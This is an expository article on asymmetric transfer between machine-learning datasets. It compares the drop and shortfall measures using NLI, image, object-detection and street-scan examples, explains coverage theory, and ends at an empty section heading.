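# Asymmetric Transfer Between Datasets: Why a Model Can Do Well on a Harder Test Set and Fail on an Easier One

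## What a directional gap between datasets is, and how to measure one

A machine-learning model learns a task from labelled examples, called the training set, and its developers then score it on examples it has not seen, called the test set. Usually, a team gathers one large pool of examples, pays people to label them, and sets part of the pool aside at random for testing. This kind of test is in-distribution, because the same process produced the training and test data. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different process, such as one with different sources of photographs, different writers, or different labelling instructions.

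The result of an out-of-distribution test can depend on its direction. Suppose two teams build datasets A and B for the same task. A model trained on A may do well on B, while the same kind of model trained on B does badly on A. This difference is a directional gap. Training on harder data does not reliably prepare a model for easier data, and some models do well on a harder test set but fail on an easier one. Explaining the gap requires measuring it first, and two reasonable measures can give opposite answers from the same scores.

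### The transfer matrix

The source is the dataset a model learns from, and the target is the dataset it is tested on. A transfer matrix is a table with one row for each source and one column for each target. The in-distribution scores are on the diagonal, and the out-of-distribution scores are everywhere else.

The practice goes back to computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images that contain a car, one on each of six collections of photographs with labelled objects, including PASCAL VOC, ImageNet and Caltech-101. They gave every classifier the same amount of training data, 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. On average, a classifier scored 53.4 on its own collection and 27.5 on the other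 five.

The table was also lopsided. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored 44.2 on Caltech-101, and the one trained on Caltech-101 scored 19.5 on PASCAL. Torralba and Efros also measured this asymmetry by estimating how many training examples from one collection are needed to match one example from another. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one example from LabelMe, another of the six collections, was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. For a detector tested on LabelMe, one PASCAL example was worth 0.50 of a LabelMe example.

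Torralba and Efros introduced the problem with a game, Name That Dataset, in which the player sees an image and guesses which of twelve datasets it came from. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,000 images from each dataset was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Most of these datasets were meant to sample the visual world at large, yet each had recognisable characteristics. Torralba and Efros suspected four causes: how the builders selected images, how photographers frame their subjects, how annotators draw the line between categories, and which images each dataset includes as examples of "not a car".

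Networks can still tell datasets apart when the collections are larger and less curated. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to distinguish three very large sets of web images, and it reached 84.7% accuracy against a chance level of 33.3%. The features that identify a dataset may be irrelevant to any task, so this accuracy does not necessarily predict poor transfer. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the accuracy to image resolution. The three sets differ in their usual image size, and shrinking every image to a common size leaves traces that a network can use. When they gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the sets, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that set. Grouping real images by content, without using the dataset labels, recovered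 the right set for 46.95% of them, close to the 45.4% that people scored when they tried to identify the dataset.

That figure may underestimate how much the contents differ. Clustering finds the most prominent groups in the data, which may not match the datasets, and a linear classifier using the same image features got 66.91%. But the dispute shows why the game cannot replace the matrix. A high score at Name That Dataset means that two datasets differ, but finding out whether the difference hurts performance requires training a model on one and testing it on the other.

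Researchers now also build transfer matrices for probes, which are small models, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that estimate how much of its answer a language model still has to write. Each cell compares the probe's error with the error of always guessing the target's median. In the off-diagonal cells, where the training and test datasets differ, probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 cells, and probes trained on synthetic datasets did so in 2 of 28. This is a difference between kinds of source dataset, not a directional gap in the strict sense, because the 44 cells include transfers between natural-language datasets.

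### Three datasets for one task

A small matrix from research on natural language inference (NLI) shows the measurement problem plainly. In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the hypothesis.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the hypotheses for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

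Captions describe visible scenes in short, concrete sentences, so they leave out most of what people do with language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the writing procedure nearly unchanged but drew the premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, fiction and travel guides. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Five genres supply the training set, and all ten appear in the tests. In one pair labeled neutral, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", from the online magazine Slate, and a worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" in response.

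SICK, released in 2014, is older and far smaller, with just under 10,000 pairs. Its sentences come mainly from image captions, as in SNLI, but its makers produced the pairs partly automatically. Wijnholds and Moortgat (2021), who translated the dataset into Dutch in *SICKNL*, point out that SICK's inferences depend on identifiable constructions such as negation or the choice of quantifier. A typical contradiction pairs "There is no man wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle" with "One man is wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle". SICK uses only 2,328 distinct words, compared with 37,026 in SNLI.

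Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six kinds of model on SNLI and on MultiNLI and tested them on all three datasets. The best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers adapt it to a task by further training, called fine-tuning. Its scores are dated now, but they cover nearly every pairing of training set and test set.

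| Source | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

*Accuracy of BERT-base, in per cent, from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis.*

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis left out the row with SICK as the source because the dataset is so small. Without that row, we can't tell whether 56.9 is a bad score or SICK is simply difficult. We need SICK's native score, meaning the score of the same kind of model trained on SICK's own training data. In *MonaLog*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the same size of BERT on SICK's 4,439 training pairs and got 86.74%, averaged over six runs. Wijnholds and Moortgat got 87.34%, which is slightly inflated because it is the best of 20 passes through the training data.

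SICK is easier for BERT than MultiNLI by native score, 86.7 against 84.0, yet BERT trained on SNLI scores 75.5 on MultiNLI and only 56.9 on SICK. Hu and colleagues report that always answering with SICK's most common label would score 56.36 on its test set. So after training on half a million pairs about photo captions, the model does about as well as a constant answer on another set of sentences about photo captions, probably because SICK's annotators applied the label "contradiction" more narrowly than SNLI's did.

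### Drop and shortfall

Between SNLI and MultiNLI the scores exist in both directions, which allows a proper comparison. Write S(A, B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. There are two natural baselines for deciding how much a model loses when it moves from A to B:

drop from A to B = S(A, A) − S(A, B)

shortfall from A to B = S(B, B) − S(A, B)

The drop compares the model's score on the target dataset with its score on the dataset it trained on, while the shortfall compares it with the score of a model trained on the target. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the first the source drop and the second the target drop, and observe that most research on robustness reports only the source drop.

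For BERT, the drop and the shortfall rank SNLI and MultiNLI in opposite orders as training sources. The drop, measured from the model's accuracy on the source test set, is 90.4 − 75.5 = 14.9 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 84.0 − 80.4 = 3.6 points from MultiNLI to SNLI. By this measure MultiNLI, the harder dataset, is a much better source. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis drew that conclusion and took it as a sign that training on several genres helps. The shortfall, measured from the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset, is 84.0 − 75.5 = 8.5 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 90.4 − 80.4 = 10.0 points from MultiNLI to SNLI, which makes MultiNLI the worse source by 1.5 points.

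A margin of 1.5 points on one model could be an accident. The same reversal appears in all six.

| Model | Drop, SNLI to MultiNLI | Drop, MultiNLI to SNLI | Shortfall, SNLI to MultiNLI | Shortfall, MultiNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 30.4 | 9.3 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 30.3 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 28.8 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 24.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
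| BERT-base | 14.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

*Percentage points, worked out from the accuracies in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis.*

The models range from networks that encode each sentence separately (BiLSTM-max and HBMP) to one with a built-in dictionary of word relations (KIM), so the pattern does not depend on one architecture. It follows from the arithmetic. Subtract the loss in one direction from the loss in the other, and the terms rearrange into two differences:

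drop(A to B) − drop(B to A) = [S(B, A) − S(A, B)] + [S(A, A) − S(B, B)]

shortfall(A to B) − shortfall(B to A) = [S(B, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(A, A) − S(B, B)]

The first bracket in both lines is the directional gap in raw score, which for BERT is 80.4 − 75.5 = 4.9. The second bracket is the difference between the two native scores, 90.4 − 84.0 = 6.4. Adding them gives the gap in drop, 11.3 points, and subtracting the second from the first gives the gap in shortfall, −1.5. These two results always differ by twice the difference in native scores, here 2 × 6.4 = 12.8 points, however well the models transfer. The gap in raw score is always halfway between them. If two datasets have equal native scores, all three gaps are equal. If the native scores differ by more than the raw gap, the gaps in drop and shortfall have opposite signs, so the choice of measure determines which direction of transfer looks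 worse.

A large enough difference in native scores produces strange results. In Torralba and Efros's table for finding images of people, the classifier trained and tested on Caltech-101 scored 99.6, and the one trained and tested on ImageNet scored 20.7. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101, for a drop of −56.0 points and a shortfall of 22.9. The Caltech-101 classifier scored 22.5 on ImageNet, slightly better than ImageNet's own, for a drop of 77.1 and a shortfall of −1.8. Judged by drop, ImageNet transfers to Caltech-101 far better than Caltech-101 transfers to ImageNet, but shortfall reverses the order. Neither measure shows that this kind of classifier could hardly find people in ImageNet at all, whatever it had trained on.

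Calderon and colleagues call a case like ImageNet to Caltech-101 "unobserved" because the model falls short of what training on the target would have given, but the drop alone shows an improvement. Their study covers more than 14,000 combinations of source, target and model. On NLI, where they used five MultiNLI genres with 50,000 training pairs each, the difference in native scores accounted for 83% of the variance in the drop of fine-tuned models and 6% of the variance in the shortfall. This is partly true by definition, since the drop equals the shortfall plus the difference in native scores. Still, a large drop alone is weak evidence of poor transfer, because often the target was just harder. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, or the shortfall if there is room for only one.

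They also point out that the average drop and the average shortfall are equal over a full matrix, where every dataset serves as both source and target. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect overall claims about how robust a model is. It does matter for a directional gap, which always concerns a single pair of datasets.

The drop is the right measure for someone who has a model's advertised accuracy and wants to know how much lower to expect it to be on new data. The shortfall measures how much a model loses by training on the source instead of the target's own training data, which is closer to what people mean when they say that one dataset "transfers" to another. In the SICK column, the SNLI-trained model scores higher than the MultiNLI-trained one. The shortfalls, 29.8 points for SNLI and 31.7 for MultiNLI, match that order, but the drops, 33.5 and 29.0, reverse it.

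The shortfall also has weaknesses. It requires labelled training data from the target, which people testing a model in the field seldom have. It treats the native score as a fair standard, although that score can be too high when annotators' habits leave clues to the answers. It also ignores that the same number of points is a larger relative change when the error rate is low. On SNLI, BERT's error rate roughly doubles, from 9.6% with native training to 19.6% with MultiNLI training. On MultiNLI, it rises by about half, from 16.0% with native training to 24.5% with SNLI training. In relative terms, the asymmetry looks larger than the 1.5-point difference in shortfall suggests.

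### How far the SNLI and MultiNLI figures can be trusted

The comparison does not control for training set size. SNLI's training set has 550,152 pairs and MultiNLI's has 392,702, so the SNLI-trained models saw 40% more examples. That probably raises SNLI's native score a little, which also increases the shortfall of any model trained on another dataset and tested on SNLI. This could explain all of BERT's 1.5-point margin, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other five models, whose margins run from 3.5 to 4.9 points.

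MultiNLI has no public test labels, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored it on the development set, which researchers normally use for tuning a model. If tuning inflated MultiNLI's native score, correcting for it would widen the disagreement between drop and shortfall. For SICK, the transferred models were tested on all 9,840 pairs, while the native score comes from the 4,906 pairs in the official test portion.

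Transfer scores also vary between laboratories. For ESIM, one of the six architectures, Williams and colleagues had earlier reported 60.7% when training on MultiNLI and testing on SNLI, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 66.4%. That difference of almost six points is larger than any of the asymmetries in shortfall.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, on equal-sized training sets of 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI. They removed the neutral pairs so that differences in how annotators use that label would not interfere. For the largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, the drop was 10.1 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 2.2 points back. The shortfall was larger in the opposite direction, at 3.0 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 9.3 points back. The other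 six models show the same reversal, as expected given that SNLI's native score was 7.1 to 19.2 points higher than MultiNLI's.

Raw scores were higher from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI in three cases out of seven, and lower in four. They also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 24.8 points over three runs. With equal and very small training sets, these experiments therefore show no consistent directional gap in raw score between the two datasets. MultiNLI's advantage as a source in the BERT matrix may depend on large training sets, the neutral pairs or the older models, and these experiments cannot separate the three. The safest way to report a directional gap is to give all four scores, each from several runs, so that readers can calculate whichever difference they need.

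### What "harder" means

Claims that a model does or doesn't transfer from hard data to easy data depend on how "hard" is defined. This literature uses at least four definitions, and they do not always rank datasets in the same order.

A dataset is usually called harder than another when its native score is lower. By this definition, MultiNLI is harder than SNLI for every model in the tables above. The definition is convenient because native scores are already on the diagonal of the matrix, but those scores depend on the kind of model and the amount of training data as well as the dataset.

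A dataset that is harder for a model isn't necessarily harder for people. When Williams and colleagues had annotators relabel a sample of pairs, individual annotators matched the majority label 88.7% of the time on MultiNLI and 89.0% on SNLI, while the 2017 model ESIM scored 72.2% and 86.7%. Whatever made MultiNLI harder for ESIM had little effect on human agreement. Bowman and colleagues report 84% agreement on SICK, which would make it the hardest of the three for people. But agreement is only a proxy for difficulty. People can disagree about a simple pair of sentences if their instructions leave the label open, so some researchers ask people to rate difficulty directly.

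"Harder" can also mean more varied in content. MultiNLI has ten genres and premises that average 22.3 words, compared with one genre and 14.1 words in SNLI. By that standard, SICK is by far the easiest of the three because its vocabulary is tiny.

Some test sets are hard because their builders designed them to fool models. For ANLI, people wrote examples in successive rounds until they fooled the NLI models of the time. PAWS consists of sentence pairs with scrambled word order, which catch models that rely on shared vocabulary. The largest OPT model that Boglioni and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI, 53.0% on ANLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. These examples may not be hard for a model with different weaknesses from the ones the builders targeted.

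### Candidate causes

Researchers have proposed six kinds of cause for a directional gap, and several can operate at once:

- Coverage: one dataset contains the kinds of case that the other tests, but the reverse is not true.
- Shortcut features: some property of the input predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task generally, and the model relies on it instead of the core features, which determine the label in every dataset.
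- Annotation artefacts: annotators created such shortcuts themselves, by the way they wrote or labelled the examples.
- Label conventions: the annotators of the two datasets followed different rules, written or tacit, for assigning the same labels.
- Label noise: one dataset has more labels that are wrong by its own convention.
- Manufactured difficulty: the builders of one dataset chose its examples because a particular model got them wrong.

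## Coverage of the test cases by the training data

Transfer can be asymmetric even when every label is correct and the same rule assigns the labels in both datasets. A difference in the proportions of each kind of case is enough to cause this. Errors on a kind of case that is rare in the source dataset add very little to the training loss, so training does little to remove them. If that kind of case is common in the target dataset, the same errors greatly lower the model's score there.

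Suppose two datasets of street photographs differ only in their share of night photographs, which is 1% in dataset A and 50% in dataset B. The rest show daylight. A model that gets every daylight photograph right and every night photograph wrong has an error rate of 1% on A and 50% on B. But if a model has an error rate of 1% on B, its error rate on A is at most just under 2%, because even if all its errors fall on daylight photographs, it gets only 2% of those wrong.

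The same reasoning works for any number of kinds of case. Write p for the share of one kind in the source, q for its share in the target, and e for the model's error rate on it. Adding up over all kinds gives

target error = sum of q × e = sum of (q/p) × p × e ≤ (largest q/p) × source error

The fraction q/p is a density ratio, which measures how much more common a kind of case is in the target than in the source. Its largest value is 50 from A to B and 1.98 from B to A. If the target contains a kind of case that the source lacks, the ratio is infinite, and even a perfect score on the source doesn't guarantee a good score on the target.

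### The transfer exponent

Density ratios compare inputs without accounting for the type of classifier being trained. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example where this is a problem. The source points lie on a sphere, the target points lie on a larger sphere with the same centre, and the classifiers are planes through that centre. The datasets have no points in common, so the density ratio is useless. But every plane divides both spheres in the same way, so each classifier has the same error rate on both, and transfer is perfect.

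Their own measure, the transfer exponent, compares errors instead of inputs. It uses excess error, which is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier in the class under study. Write E(P, h) for the excess error of classifier h on the source P, and E(Q, h) for its excess error on the target Q. The transfer exponent from P to Q is the smallest number ρ for which there is a constant C such that

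C × E(P, h) ≥ E(Q, h)^ρ for every classifier h in the class.

If ρ is 1, the target error is at most a fixed multiple of the source error. If ρ is 3, the target error can be as large as a constant times the cube root of the source error, which is much larger than the source error when that error is small.

Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate the asymmetry with a threshold classifier. The inputs are numbers on a line, and the correct label is positive above 0 and negative below it. A learner that puts its threshold at t instead of 0 mislabels only the inputs between 0 and t. In the target, the inputs are spread evenly, so the error rate is proportional to t. In the source, the inputs are sparser near 0. If their density at t is proportional to t², the share of inputs between 0 and t is proportional to t³, and the exponent from source to target is 3, while in the other direction it is 1.

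If the positive inputs run from 0 to 1 and only those are counted, a source error of 0.001 means the threshold is at 0.1, because 0.1³ = 0.001. The target error is then 0.1, a hundred times the source error. A model trained to an error of 0.001 on the evenly spread data instead has its threshold at 0.001, and its error on the other dataset is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

The two datasets are equally hard by native score. With 1,000 positive examples, the lowest one lies near 0.1 in the thinned-out dataset and near 0.001 in the even one. A learner that puts its threshold at the lowest positive example therefore has an error rate of about 0.001 on its own data in both cases. The scores differ only in transfer, and because the native scores are equal, drop and shortfall are equal too. Coverage is a separate property from difficulty, although broad datasets are often hard.

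The exponent ρ also determines how fast more source data helps. Without label noise, Hanneke and Kpotufe's results imply that n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples, ignoring constants. With an exponent of 3, a thousand source examples are worth about ten target examples, and a million are worth about a hundred. Torralba and Efros used a fixed exchange rate between photo collections, in which an example from one collection might be worth 0.26 of an example from another. With an exponent above 1, this rate falls as the source dataset grows, so collecting more of the same data is a poor remedy.

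These worst-case results limit the performance that any learning method can guarantee across all pairs of datasets with a given exponent, but a particular network may do better on a particular pair. There is also no practical way to estimate the exponent from two collections of photographs. The theory explains why a gap can arise and predicts its direction, but not its size.

### Why a symmetric distance misses the direction

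Much of the theory of transfer describes the relation between two datasets by a single distance. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, for example, rely on a well-known bound of the form

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between source and target + a constant

The distance between A and B is the same in both directions, and so is the constant. Only the source error depends on the direction, and it is lower for the easier dataset. Anyone using this bound to choose a direction would therefore always train on the easier dataset, whatever the coverage.

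Hanneke and Kpotufe show that such a distance can also make transfer look much harder than it is. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true threshold is 0.5. Half the source examples fall in the target's range, so source data is nearly as good as target data, and the exponent is 1. But the usual distance is the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on the two datasets, which here is 0.25. A bound that adds this distance to the source error can't fall below 0.25, however much data the learner has. Moving the true threshold towards 0 brings the distance close to 0.5 without making transfer any harder.

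Later theory still measures how well the source covers the target, but refines the measure. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, averages a negative power of the source density over the target's inputs. This average is large when many target cases lie where source cases are scarce. It remains usable when the inputs are unbounded, whereas some earlier exponents become infinite. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, describe a severe mismatch as slowing learning as much as adding dimensions to the input would. They prove that averaging many randomised models can restore the best possible learning rate in some cases where a single model of that type may fall short.

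### Borderline cases and the shared best classifier

Hanneke and Kpotufe's main analysis assumes that the best classifier for the source is also one of the best for the target. If it isn't, a model trained only on the source eventually learns the source's rule, and more source examples don't remove that rule's errors on the target. The coverage argument therefore can't explain a gap between datasets whose annotators follow different labeling conventions.

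With a shared best classifier, the exponent can even be below 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer: source data teaches the target task faster than the target's own data does. It happens when source examples crowd around the boundary. Suppose their density near 0 is proportional to 1/√t, so that the share between 0 and t is proportional to √t. A source error of 0.001 then puts the threshold at one millionth, and the target error is also one in a million. (Noisy labels in the target can have the same effect.)

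Super-transfer, which would appear in a transfer matrix as a negative shortfall, does occur. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) covers entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. On one target, models trained on other datasets did better on average than models trained on the target's own data. On a second, they kept 101.4% of the native performance for one type of model and 95.6% for another. The best sources came from a product-matching benchmark with many difficult corner cases, as the theory would suggest. A simpler explanation, also given in the paper, is that the target's training data covers its own test cases badly, which would lower the native score.

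Despite super-transfer, borderline examples may not be enough to train a classifier more flexible than a threshold. They are enough for a threshold because one that is right near the boundary is right everywhere. In a variation on the example, the source inputs lie evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and the target inputs evenly between −1 and 1. A threshold's target error is then a tenth of its source error, as long as the threshold stays in the source's range. But a classifier that can switch its answer more than once along the line could be right between −0.1 and 0.1 and wrong everywhere else, which would give it no errors on the source and an error rate of 90% on the target.

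The model mislabels the clear cases, which are far from the boundary and whose labels aren't determined by the training data. Neural networks can fit the same training data and still label these cases differently, although the labels they assign aren't random. Experiments are needed to find out whether they extend a rule from borderline cases to clear ones. A hard training set is certain to cover an easy test set only if it also contains the easy cases.

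### Learned features

A neural network learns features from its input, and a dataset may or may not cover the features another task needs. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022) studied this with a two-layer network in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*. They trained the network on the source, froze the first layer, which computes the features, and retrained the last layer on labelled examples from the target. In the transfer matrices above, by contrast, models receive no target labels. Retraining the last layer can correct a bad rule for combining features, so the experiment measures only whether the features themselves are useful.

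The hard dataset contained all the handwritten letters in the EMNIST collection, divided into two classes. The easy dataset kept only some of the letters, with the same two classes. When target examples were few, features learned on the full set improved accuracy on the reduced set by about 10 points over two baselines, a network trained from scratch and a network with a random first layer. Features learned on the reduced set improved accuracy on the full set by about 5 points. The reduced set was easier for every method, which left less room for improvement, yet accuracy on it improved more. This asymmetry may also arise because a few examples are not enough to train a last layer on the harder task, however good the features are.

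Gerace and colleagues then reproduced the asymmetry in artificial data, where they controlled the features. Each example starts as a list of random numbers, whose length is the latent dimension. A fixed set of features, one per number, turns the list into an input of 1,000 values, and a rule applied to the list gives the label. The hard dataset had a latent dimension of 400 and the easy one 100. The gain from transfer was above 10 points from hard to easy and about 5 points from easy to hard.

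In this model, the asymmetry arises because the two datasets share 100 features, in slightly altered form, which are all of the easy dataset's features but only a quarter of the hard one's. Training on the easy dataset therefore gives a network no information about the other 300. Gerace and colleagues also varied the number of features in each dataset while keeping the sum at 500, to compare transfer in opposite directions with the same number of shared features. The gain was consistently larger when the target was the simpler dataset.

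### House numbers and handwritten digits

The best-known image example uses two datasets of digits, MNIST and SVHN. MNIST contains black-and-white handwritten digits centred on a plain background. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, often with clutter around the digit. Ganin and Lempitsky got a native accuracy of 99.5% on MNIST and 92.4% on SVHN, so SVHN is the harder dataset.

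*Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) reports plain transfer scores in both directions. A network trained on SVHN got 70.1% on MNIST, and a network trained on MNIST got 34.9% on SVHN. With Ganin and Lempitsky's native scores as the baseline, the drop is 22.3 points and the shortfall 29.4 points from SVHN to MNIST, compared with 64.6 and 57.5 points from MNIST to SVHN. The baselines come from a different laboratory's networks, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter. SVHN, the harder dataset, is the better source by every measure, whereas the measures disagree for SNLI and MultiNLI.

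Several explanations in the literature amount to coverage. Ganin and Lempitsky expected the SVHN model to be more general because SVHN is more diverse. *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* (2016) points to colour and occlusion in SVHN, which MNIST lacks. *Contrastive Domain Adaptation* (2021) attributes the difficulty of transferring from MNIST to SVHN to the lower intrinsic dimension of MNIST, which is the real-data counterpart of the latent dimension in Gerace and colleagues' model. *Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives two reasons, that SVHN is the more complex source and that MNIST is easier to classify. The ease of classifying MNIST raises the score of any model tested on it. Comparing shortfalls removes most of this effect but still leaves a gap of 28 points.

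Two other experiments by Ganin and Lempitsky come closer to a controlled test. They made a copy of MNIST, called MNIST-M, by blending each digit with a patch from a colour photograph. The digits and labels stayed the same, and people can still read them easily. A network trained on MNIST got 57.5% on the copy, against a native score of 98.9%, so missing one kind of variation is enough to cause a shortfall of 41 points. They also trained a network on 500,000 computer-generated digits, varying the typeface, position, colours, background and blur to resemble SVHN. It got 86.7% on SVHN, only 5.8 points below the native score. A network can therefore do well on SVHN after training on other data, though the generated set was also much larger than MNIST.

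More evidence comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model is trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), published methods reached between 70.7% and 99.3% accuracy from SVHN to MNIST. From MNIST to SVHN, the best result without problem-specific tuning was 81.7%, and one method reached 97.0% with it. Since unlabelled images contain no information about how annotators assign labels, the success of these methods suggests that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets and that MNIST-trained models fail on SVHN mainly because they haven't been trained on images like those in SVHN. According to the survey, few papers report results for the harder direction, which makes published transfer results look better than they are.

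*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) found the same direction of transfer in chest X-rays. Adaptation worked better from datasets in which healthy and diseased images overlap to datasets in which they separate cleanly. The cleanly separated datasets were good targets for adaptation but weak sources.

### Photographs, sketches and driving scenes

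DomainNet is a collection of pictures of the same objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings. Gerace and colleagues point out that in earlier results on DomainNet, models trained on photographs did better on paintings than models trained on black-and-white sketches. This compares two sources on one target, so it is evidence about which source is richer, not about a directional gap. It still fits the coverage argument, because black-and-white sketches have no colour and little texture, while most paintings have both.

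Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, have been scored in both directions, and the gaps are large. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of detector on each of four datasets. COCO and Objects365 contain many kinds of everyday scenes, with 80 and 365 object classes. Cityscapes and BDD100K contain driving scenes, with 8 and 10 classes. For each pair of datasets, they scored only the shared classes.

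| Source | Tested on COCO | Tested on Objects365 | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Objects365 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| BDD100K | 1.9 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |

*Mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, from Chakraborty and colleagues.*

The broader dataset is the better source in each of these pairs. COCO to Cityscapes scores 20.6 and the reverse 1.5, Objects365 to COCO scores 28.6 and the reverse 4.6, and BDD100K to Cityscapes scores 27.5 and the reverse 2.5. The discussion of these results needs careful reading because Chakraborty and colleagues swap the training and test sets in much of it and call Cityscapes the most transferable source. The directions given here follow the header of their table and fit their abstract, where they report that transfer fails worst from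 driving datasets to general ones.

The two driving datasets make the cleanest comparison. All eight Cityscapes classes also occur in BDD100K, so the labels differ little, while BDD100K adds night, rain and snow. The shortfall is 12.7 points when a model trained on BDD100K is tested on Cityscapes, and 27.3 points in the other direction. BDD100K is again the harder dataset by native score. It also has many more training images than Cityscapes, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not equalise the amounts, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

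For the general datasets, differences in class names are another possible cause. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by replacing each predicted name with the closest name in the target's list, as judged by a model that compares word meanings. This raised every transfer score, but by at most 3.6 points. Objects365 to COCO rose to 32.2 and COCO to Objects365 to 8.2, so the gap in raw score stayed at 24 points.

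### Removing cases from the source

Comparing existing datasets can't isolate coverage, because any two of them differ in many ways. A better test is to remove some kinds of case from one source and measure how transfer changes. *BhopalMLS* (Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani, 2026) did this with laser scans of streets. A scanner records a street as a cloud of points, and the model assigns each point to a class such as building, road or vehicle. For each class, intersection over union is the number of points that have that class in both the prediction and the true label, as a percentage of the points that have it in either. The score is the mean of these percentages over all classes.

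Their own dataset covers about 10 kilometres of crowded market streets in Bhopal, India. They compared it with one other Indian dataset and three from Canada, France and Germany.

| Other dataset | Bhopal to other | Other to Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Ke-MLS (India) | 56.8 | 34.0 |
| Toronto-3D (Canada) | 77.3 | 51.7 |
| Paris-Lille-3D (France) | 55.7 | 27.1 |
| SemanticKITTI (Germany) | 40.1 | 35.5 |

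*Mean intersection over union for the model Utonia, from Chauhan and colleagues.*

Bhopal was the better source in all four pairs, and a second model gave the same result. The gap in raw score averaged 21.5 points over both models. The pair with Ke-MLS is especially useful because both datasets have native scores on the same 12 classes. Those scores are 71.3 for Bhopal and 66.7 for Ke-MLS, so Bhopal is the easier dataset. However, the shortfall is 9.9 points when a model trained on Bhopal is tested on Ke-MLS, and 37.3 points when a model trained on Ke-MLS is tested on Bhopal. Difficulty does not explain why the shortfall is larger on the easier dataset, but the training data's coverage of the test cases might.

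Chauhan and colleagues then retrained Utonia on reduced versions of the Bhopal data, all with the same number of labelled points. The control was a random sample. When each class kept only its most common subtype, so that all the vehicles were two-wheelers, transfer to the other datasets averaged 13.0 points lower than with the control. Keeping the full range of subtypes but only the regularly shaped streets did not change transfer.

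The fourth version was as narrow as the second, with one subtype per class, but its vehicles were cars instead of two-wheelers. This change alone recovered 7.5 of the 13.0 points. Vehicle scores rose from 4–14 to 70–95, because vehicles in the other datasets are mostly cars. The full Bhopal data has 15 subtypes of vehicle, including cars, auto-rickshaws and hand-carts. Its variety helps because it happens to include what the targets contain, and one well-chosen subtype can replace much of that variety. The second model gave similar results, losing 13.3 points with the version without variety.

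### When the easier dataset is not inside the harder one

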